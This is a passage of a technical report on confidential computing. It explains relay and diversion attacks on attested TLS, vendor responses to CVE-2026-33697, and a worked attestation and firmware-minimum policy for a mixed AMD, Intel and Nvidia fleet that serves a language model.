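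TDX Connect, Intel's extension for protected devices, strengthens the link inside the machine by encrypting it in hardware and letting an approved device access the virtual machine's private memory directly. On the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested, the driver instead encrypts data in software and copies it through buffers in shared memory. With TDX Connect, the virtual machine checks the device's identity and measurements before approving it, and the TDX module then helps stop the host from substituting another device. A remote client still learns about this connection through the CPU's attestation, so TDX Connect does not solve the problem of forged quotes.

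Encrypting the link does not hide the timing or size of transfers from the host, which can read the shared buffers but cannot decrypt their contents. The CPU also sends the GPU many small commands. In one test program, each step of text generation needed about 181, unless the software grouped them into a single batch. Asad and Grunseid measured how much these commands slow the system down but did not test whether the pattern of commands reveals anything about a prompt.

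### Diverting a connection to a compromised machine

Most internet services encrypt their connections with TLS. The client chooses a secret number *x* and sends *gˣ*, where *g* is a public value. The server chooses its own secret number *y* and sends *gʸ*. Both can then calculate *gˣʸ* and derive their encryption keys from it, but an eavesdropper cannot. The server signs its side of the exchange, and an ordinary certificate shows whose signature it is.

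Attested TLS adds an attestation report to this process. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports a weakness in Intel's RA-TLS and in a draft internet standard, both of which replace the ordinary certificate with attestation evidence. The client can check which software the server runs, but no longer has a certificate showing that it reached the intended provider's server.

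The weakness allows a diversion attack. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes an attacker who controls the network and has the attestation key of one machine, which can be anywhere in the world. The attacker redirects a client's connection from the intended provider to that machine and forges a report that the client accepts.

Requiring an ordinary certificate as well as the attestation report makes diversion harder for an outsider. It does not protect users from a dishonest provider, which already holds the certificate for its own service.

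### Relaying a genuine report

In a relay attack, the attacker uses a genuine report from another machine. The attacker doesn't need a stolen attestation key, but in the main version of the attack does need the private key that the genuine virtual machine uses to sign the TLS exchange.

Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, was vulnerable to this. Its virtual machine created a new key pair for each connection and asked the hardware to sign a report containing:

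report data = hash(server's public key, client's nonce)

Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina explain in *TLS and TEEs* how an attacker between the client and the server could exploit this design. The attacker forwards the client's request to the genuine virtual machine and receives a valid report. The attacker also extracts the virtual machine's private TLS key, chooses their own secret number *z*, and sends the client *gᶻ* in place of *gʸ*. They sign this exchange with the stolen key and attach the genuine report.

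The client and the attacker now share *gˣᶻ*, so the attacker can read everything the client sends. The report data does not depend on *y* or *z*, so the client cannot tell that the report belongs to a different connection.

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to examine seven ways of tying a report to a TLS connection during the initial exchange, or handshake. None of the seven prevented relay attacks.

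| What the report includes | Where it is in use |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's earlier design |
| Separate attestation nonce | No system listed |
| Early exporter, a value calculated partway through the handshake | No system listed |
| Server's public key | No system listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No system listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's updated design, a Confidential Computing Consortium project |
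| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | An earlier draft internet standard |

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) mixes up the two attacks. It says the research is about diversion, then cites the seven failed methods, which are a result about relay attacks. Sardar and colleagues started from a version of the protocol that already prevented diversion and found that relay attacks still worked.

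### How serious CVE-2026-33697 is

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists CVE-2026-33697 as affecting Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel. According to its entry, *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an attacker could extract the TLS key through physical access, speculative execution or another side channel. No patch was available when NVD published the entry in March 2026.

Sardar and colleagues give the flaw's severity score as 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked, and note that TEE.fail has no CVE. They conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is misleading because the relay attack first needs another attack, possibly one with a lower score, to expose the TLS key.

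Cocos AI also makes the attack harder by using a new key for each connection, since the attacker has to extract the key before the client times out. An attacker who can do this might be able to read prompts directly from the virtual machine. The relay is more useful to an attacker who can recover a key but cannot follow all the data in memory.

A weak random-number generator could also make the key guessable. Sardar and colleagues cite CVE-2025-62626, a flaw that could cause some AMD Zen 5 processors to return numbers that were not random enough while reporting success. They do not claim that this exposed any service's TLS key.

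Some related bugs are simpler. In an August 2026 advisory with a severity score of 9.1, Cocos AI reported that its AMD verifier could accept evidence with empty or missing report data. Such a report has no link to the connection. Sardar and colleagues also count a critical Contrast advisory about undetected changes to software images, which, judging by its title, has little to do with TLS.

### How the makers responded

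Miladinovic and colleagues, who work on Cocos AI, accepted the finding but argued that the existing design still gave meaningful protection, because an attacker had to break the TEE's memory isolation first. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* says that version 0.9.0 tied the report to a value derived from the TLS session and so eliminated "a significant class of relay attacks". The new design links the report to the keys that protect the handshake, but not directly to the later keys that protect prompts and answers. Cocos AI is still investigating how to add that direct link.

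Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast in July 2026. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) says earlier versions accepted any valid report with the expected software and firmware, whichever machine produced it. Edgeless Systems now tells customers to list the machines they expect or make sure they trust the whole network between them and the service. Contrast accepts every chip if the list of AMD chips is empty, so customers who install the update also have to fill in the list.

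Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast vulnerable in September. A list of machines does not tie the attestation report to the connection, so someone who steals a TLS key from a listed machine can still relay its report. Participants in the IETF's discussions also asked how a customer would obtain the correct identifiers.

Meta uses attested TLS in Private Processing, its system for AI features in WhatsApp. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, the security firm Trail of Bits had audited the system without finding the relay attack, and the audit did not use formal methods such as ProVerif. Meta's updated specification includes both an attestation nonce and the server's public key, the same combination used in Cocos AI 0.8.2. Sardar and colleagues say Meta's system remains vulnerable.

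Other developers abandoned the approach. The Confidential Computing Consortium project archived its code on July 22, and a vulnerable draft standard was withdrawn the next day. In September, Privasys, which makes attested TLS software, switched to performing attestation after the handshake.

### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues recommend requesting the report after the TLS handshake is complete. The client and the server can then each calculate the same value from the session's secret keys, and the virtual machine includes that value in its report. In a relay attack, the attacker has one session with the client and another with the genuine virtual machine. The two sessions produce different values, so the client rejects the relayed report.

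The connection opens before attestation finishes, so the client must hold back the prompt until it has checked the report. The server also needs a new report for each session. Flashbots, a company that builds blockchain infrastructure, first tied reports to certificates and then switched to tying them to sessions. Its *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance* explains that session binding proved a poor fit for large systems that need fast responses.

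Session binding stops an attacker from reusing a genuine report, but not from forging one. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can open a session with the client, calculate the session's binding value and sign a false report that contains it.

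## A verifier policy for a mixed fleet serving a language model

Suppose a company runs its language model on 200 servers rented from a cloud operator and wants to stop the operator from copying the model's weights or reading users' prompts. The fleet has 40 AMD Milan servers, 70 Genoa, 50 Turin and 40 Intel servers with TDX. Each server has eight Nvidia GPUs. The company stores the weights encrypted, and a key service on its own premises sends the decryption key only to machines that pass its policy. The AMD minimums below come from AMD's bulletins.

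The key service first checks each report's signature and compares its measurement with that of a software image the company has approved. The rest of the policy covers whether the machine running that software is acceptable.

### Which processors to accept

The policy accepts Genoa, Turin and Intel TDX servers and rejects every Milan server. An attacker with a Milan chip's root seed can sign a report for any firmware version, so raising the minimum firmware version does not help.

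The refusal can't rely on the processor family written in the report, because the same attacker can write anything there:

| Evidence | Can someone with a Milan root seed falsify it? |
|---|---|
| Family, model and stepping in the report | Yes |
| All four sets of version numbers | Yes |
| Measurement, launch policy and platform-information bits | Yes |
| Chip ID in the report | Yes, but AMD's certificate for the false ID will not match the signature |
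| AMD's certificate chain | No |

Shen and Qin explain that the chip ID is a public key derived from the chip's old fixed key. Verifiers use it with the version numbers to fetch the right certificate from AMD, which issues these certificates under a separate chain for each generation. The key service therefore accepts the Genoa and Turin chains but not Milan's. If an attacker uses a Milan key to sign a report labeled "Genoa", no certificate in the Genoa chain matches the signature.

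The company also lists the chip IDs of its 120 Genoa and Turin servers and the platform identifiers of its 40 Intel servers. This stops the operator from substituting a processor tampered with elsewhere. AMD lets a host mask the chip ID with zeros, so the key service refuses reports with a masked ID. It also refuses reports signed with the cloud provider's key, because that key's certificate identifies the provider, not the chip.

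A list could also admit a few chosen Milan servers. It would keep out all other Milan chips, but the operator of a listed server could still extract its root seed with software alone, so the exception makes sense only where the company already trusts the operator.

*SGX.Fail*, by Genkin and Garman, shows why the verifier has to enforce these rules itself. Secret Network's documentation said that its nodes had to use server hardware, but the network also accepted easily obtained machines with an SGX flaw disclosed in August 2022. Its community had trusted the documentation and believed that the flaw did not affect the network. The researchers registered one of these machines for less than a dollar and could then extract the secret that decrypts every transaction. Secret Network froze registration, then reopened it only to processor types without the flaw.

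### Minimum versions

For each component, the policy uses the highest minimum from AMD's bulletins on EntrySign, Fabricked, StackWarp and the flaws disclosed in May 2026:

| Component | Genoa | Turin | Source of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 12 | None | May 2026 bulletin |
| Secure processor's operating system | None | 2 | May 2026 bulletin |
| SNP firmware | 28 | 5 | Fabricked bulletin |
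| Microcode | 86 | 81 | StackWarp bulletin |

Some variants need different microcode minimums: 81 for Genoa-X, 27 for Bergamo and 78 for Turin Dense. The key service compares the components one by one and applies the minimums to the current, committed, reported and launch versions.

The first two rows are easy to overlook because the better-known attacks involve SNP firmware and microcode. In May, AMD credited the BREAKFAST team with finding two flaws in the protection of hardware settings. To confirm both fixes, a verifier has to check the boot loader on Genoa and the secure processor's operating system on Turin.

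These two numbers also show how the server started. A host can load new SNP firmware and microcode while the server is running, but it has to restart the server to change the boot loader or the secure processor's operating system. A Genoa server with SNP firmware 28 and boot loader 11 may have loaded the newer firmware on top of an old BIOS, so it could lack fixes that take effect during start-up.

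A verifier can use the same numbers to help confirm fixes that have no version number of their own. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* lists the STALEUS fix by firmware package, GenoaPI 1.0.0.H and TurinPI 1.0.0.8. The two new minimums come from those packages, which also fix the physical attack in AMD-SB-3033.

AMD tells verifiers to check platform-information bit 5 for that attack, but an earlier fix may set the same bit. According to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026), rolling a server's firmware back to before a 2024 patch could expose the server to the flaw again. An attacker running code on the old firmware might be able to set the bit, but should not be able to obtain the signing key for boot loader version 12. The policy therefore requires both the bit and the version.

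Anyone copying the minimums also has to check whether they are in hexadecimal. AMD's StackWarp bulletin lists the microcode minimum for Genoa as "56", which is 86 in decimal. A verifier that required decimal 56 would accept a Genoa server with microcode 84, which has the EntrySign fix but is vulnerable to StackWarp.

The table's minimums predate AMD's August 2026 fixes for Mior and Skyfall. The company has to raise its SNP and microcode minimums to the attestation values that AMD publishes for these fixes.

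### Required settings

The key service requires these settings:

- debugging off on every server
- multithreading off on every AMD server, and on every Intel server whose certificate shows the setting
- power-consumption readings disabled on AMD servers
- platform-information bit 5 set on AMD servers
- ciphertext hiding on for Turin
- cryptographic integrity on for Intel.

AMD describes ciphertext hiding as a Zen 5 feature, so requiring it everywhere would exclude all 70 Genoa servers. The company running the fleet accepts Genoa without it because the weights are in the GPUs' own memory while the model runs. A service with especially sensitive prompts could send them only to the Turin servers.

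The company turns multithreading off permanently because GPUs do most of its computation. Zhang and colleagues advised turning it off only temporarily. On Intel servers whose certificates do not show the setting, the company has to take the operator's word that multithreading is off.

### Accepted Intel ratings

The key service uses Intel's early list and accepts only two ratings: UpToDate, and SWHardeningNeeded if the approved image contains the software change for every applicable advisory. It refuses ConfigurationNeeded because the operator can fix the problem by changing a setting. It also refuses Revoked and every OutOfDate rating.

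A separate rule requires at least TDX module 1.5.24, the first version that fixes all the flaws Google's reviewers found. This minimum will probably also need to be raised. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories covering over 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026. The vulnerabilities included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and some of the 200 had no fix yet. Intel's February requirements predate all of them, so an UpToDate rating based on those requirements doesn't show that any have been fixed. The company has to read each TDX advisory, work out which component it affects and set its own minimum version.

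### GPU reference values

Each server must supply eight GPU reports that match Nvidia's reference values. The approved image challenges each GPU directly, sets up an encrypted session with it and rejects any GPU in debug mode. An old VBIOS would still match Nvidia's values for that version, so the key service also enforces the company's own minimum VBIOS version. The driver needs no separate minimum because it is part of the measured image.

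If one GPU fails verification, the whole server fails, because when a server spreads a model over eight GPUs, each one holds part of the weights and processes intermediate results from users' prompts.

### Revocation and fresh reports

The key service checks revocation information from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, and the company's own list of withdrawn machines. If a vendor's service is unavailable, the key service uses a saved copy for up to 24 hours, but only for machines already in use. This keeps the fleet running through a short outage at one vendor and limits how long the key service can miss a new revocation.

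To rule out old and relayed reports, the key service opens an encrypted session for every key request, sends a new nonce and asks for a report that contains the nonce and a value derived from the session. It sends the decryption key through the same session.

### Re-checking running machines

Each running server must produce a new report every hour and whenever the policy changes. The company's gateway stops sending prompts to a server that fails.

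If the operator has already stolen the key and copied the encrypted weights, it can decrypt that copy even after the server fails a later check. A new key protects only later versions of the model. Re-checking is therefore much more useful for protecting future prompts than for protecting weights already on the server, so the company is stricter about releasing a key than about letting a running server continue.

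Some fixes, such as those for the three Turin flaws that Google Cloud warned about, require a patched image. The company then removes the old image's measurement from its approved list, and virtual machines that still run the old image fail their next check.

### Ten sample reports

The table lists seven reports from AMD servers, all with the required settings. All four sets of versions are the same unless the table gives two values.

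| Server | Boot loader | Secure processor's operating system | SNP firmware | Microcode | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genoa A | 10 | 0 | 22 | 84 | Refuse |
| Genoa B | 11 | 0 | 28 | 86 | Refuse |
| Genoa C | 12 | 0 | 28 | 86 | Accept |
| Turin A | 1 | 2 | 5 running and at launch, 4 committed and reported | 81 | Refuse until the operator commits the update |
| Turin B | 1 | 2 | 5 now, 4 at launch | 81 | Refuse until the virtual machine restarts |
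| Milan | 4 | 0 | 29 | 222 | Refuse |
| Milan key, labeled "Genoa" | 12 | 0 | 28 | 86 | Refuse |

Genoa A's SNP firmware is one version below the EntrySign fix, which AMD lists as version 23. Its microcode meets the EntrySign minimum, so a verifier that checked only the microcode would accept it. Under the current policy, Genoa A's boot loader, SNP firmware and microcode are all too old. Genoa B fails only because of its boot loader, which suggests the operator never installed the new BIOS.

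Turin A has the right firmware but signs under the old version, like the Milan server in Red Hat's bug report. It will pass once the operator commits the update, because its virtual machine started on version 5. Turin B's virtual machine started on flawed firmware, and committing an update cannot show whether the host exploited the flaw before installing it.

The Milan server meets the SNP and microcode minimums that AMD lists for its generation. It may be uncompromised, but an attacker with the root seed could produce the same report. The last server's report has the same version numbers as Genoa C's but fails because its signature leads to the wrong certificate chain.

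The other three reports involve GPUs or Intel processors. A fourth-generation Xeon with TDX module 1.5.16 is UpToDate on Intel's default list but OutOfDate on the early list, so the key service refuses it. Another Intel server, with module 1.5.24, is rated SWHardeningNeeded but passes because the approved image contains the one software change that its advisory requires. A Turin server meets every processor rule, and all eight of its GPUs match Nvidia's reference values, but the key service refuses it because one GPU has a VBIOS below the company's minimum.

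### How long to tolerate an old version

Genkin and Garman found that BIOS updates appeared 37 to 329 days after major SGX flaws became public. They blame the delays on a complicated manual process and BIOS makers' fear of leaving computers unable to start. Until an update arrives, a service must either accept vulnerable machines or refuse customers who can't yet install one.

PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on computers, accepted machines that Intel rated out of date. It relied on SGX to protect the disc keys, and the researchers extracted some of them. Genkin and Garman suggest that PowerDVD's maker could hardly make millions of ordinary users update their BIOS, because many were not technical. A data center operator can't use that reason to justify leaving its machines out of date.

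Attackers may also know in advance how long a gap will last. When the flaw that affected Secret Network became public in August 2022, a public announcement delayed enforcement of the patch until March or April 2023, according to Genkin and Garman. Secret Network kept out new vulnerable machines before then by freezing registration.

If the key service gives the whole fleet a grace period because one server is slow to update, an operator can downgrade every other server to the old firmware version and exploit its flaw there. The company therefore never lowers the minimum version for the whole fleet. It grants exceptions to individual chip IDs, each with an expiry date. The operator can still exploit a server that has an exception, but cannot bring back the flaw on the others.

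The length of an exception should depend on how long operators have had the fix. Google and AMD delayed disclosing EntrySign to give customers time to update, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* (2025). An operator who used the seven-week delay to update did not need much more time after the disclosure. For Fabricked, operators had about four months.

The company uses these limits:

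| Situation | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| A new server, or a request for a new model's key | None |
| A running server whose fix reached server makers at least six weeks before disclosure | 14 days after disclosure |
| A running server whose fix arrived later | 14 days after its BIOS update appears |
| Any running server | No more than 90 days after disclosure |

These limits are a judgment about risk. The 90-day limit would have excluded servers from the slowest BIOS makers in the SGX study, so the company should ask server makers how quickly they deliver updates before renting their machines.

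Mior is a harder case because AMD doesn't plan to give server makers the platform firmware until December 2026. Refusing every AMD server until then would leave only the 40 Intel machines. The company therefore requires the August SEV firmware and gives its AMD servers exceptions until the end of January 2027, but sends them no new model in the meantime. The operator could still use Mior against the existing model, a risk the company accepts to keep the service running.

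### The cost of refusing machines

Refusing Milan removes 40 servers and 320 GPUs. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, leaving those GPUs idle would cost $23,040 a day, or about $8.4 million a year. The actual loss should be smaller, because the operator can rent out the GPUs for work that does not need confidential computing or move them to newer servers.

Suppose the service needs 130 servers at its busiest. Without the Milan servers it has 160, so 30 can be offline at once. If each update takes three hours, including testing, the operator could update the fleet in six batches over 18 hours. Most of the delay therefore comes from waiting for a BIOS update.

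Using two processor makers reduces the damage from a sudden change but doesn't remove it. If the company had to refuse every Intel server, the 120 AMD servers could handle 92% of the peak load, but if it had to refuse every AMD server, the 40 Intel servers could handle only 31%.

Before enforcing a new minimum, the company applies it to the latest report from every server and counts how many would fail. It then enforces the change, starting with a few servers. This would catch a mistake such as using one microcode minimum for both Genoa and Genoa-X.

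The key service never relaxes its rules automatically when capacity runs low, because an operator could then take servers offline to force it to accept old firmware. An emergency exception needs approval from two employees and covers only named chips. Because the company keeps its own copy of the decryption key, a mistaken lockout interrupts service but does not destroy the model.

### Who maintains the minimums

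The company should maintain the policy itself, since an operator that could edit it could approve its own old firmware. One employee reads AMD's, Intel's and Nvidia's bulletins and proposes changes, and another checks the proposed numbers against the bulletins. They sign each version of the policy and number it higher than the last, so nobody can quietly restore an earlier version.

They have to reread bulletins because AMD sometimes adds attestation values after publication, as it did for StackWarp. A monthly review is a reasonable minimum, with an immediate one whenever a vendor discloses a serious flaw in SEV-SNP, TDX or Nvidia's confidential mode.

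The company also has to override some defaults in verifiers. It uses Intel's early list instead of the standard one, and it does not use Intel's sample grace-period policy, which is too lenient about settings. If it used Edgeless Systems' open-source Contrast, it would have to fill in the list of AMD chips.

Genkin and Garman point out that all SGX users once depended on a single Intel service, although some needed strict rules quickly and others needed months to update. Each verifier can now choose between Intel's early and standard lists.

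### How the policy performs against each attack

The ratings below assume the minimums in the policy's table. "Narrows" means an attack still works on some accepted servers or needs something more to succeed.

| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of Naples' fixed key | Blocks | The policy does not accept Naples |
| Voltage attack on Milan | Blocks | The policy does not accept Milan's certificate chain |
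| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | Blocks | The policy does not accept Milan's certificate chain |
| Downgrade through AMD's faulty lock bit | Blocks | The SNP minimum excludes flawed firmware |
| EntrySign | Blocks | The SNP and microcode minimums exclude unpatched servers |
| RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BREAKFAST and STALEUS | Blocks | The required firmware packages contain or follow the fixes |
| Mior | Misses | AMD has not finished releasing the fix |
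| StackWarp | Blocks | The policy requires fixed microcode and multithreading off |
| Transient Scheduler Attacks | Narrows | AMD's first fixes left gaps |
| Skyfall | Misses | The company still has to add the August microcode minimum |
| Foreshadow | Blocks | Intel's ratings identify unpatched machines |
| PowerHooK | Blocks | The policy requires power readings to be off |
| TELESCOPE | Narrows | Some Intel certificates do not show whether hyper-threading is on |
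| TDX module flaws | Narrows | Version 1.5.24 does not fix flaws found later |
| TDXRay | Narrows | Protection depends on an approved image with an oblivious tokenizer |
| SNPeek | Narrows | Ciphertext hiding on Turin removes only one of the signals |
| SparSEEty | Blocks | The approved image runs the model on confidential GPUs |
| HyperTheft | Narrows | Genoa servers lack ciphertext hiding |
| WireTap and Battering RAM | Blocks | The accepted servers use DDR5, not DDR4 |
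| TEE.fail and DDRop | Narrows | An attacker needs physical access to a listed server |
| Borrowed GPU report | Narrows | A forged processor report can still hide the substitution |
| Diverted connection | Narrows | An attacker needs a key from a listed server |
| Relayed genuine report | Blocks | The report must contain a value from the current session |
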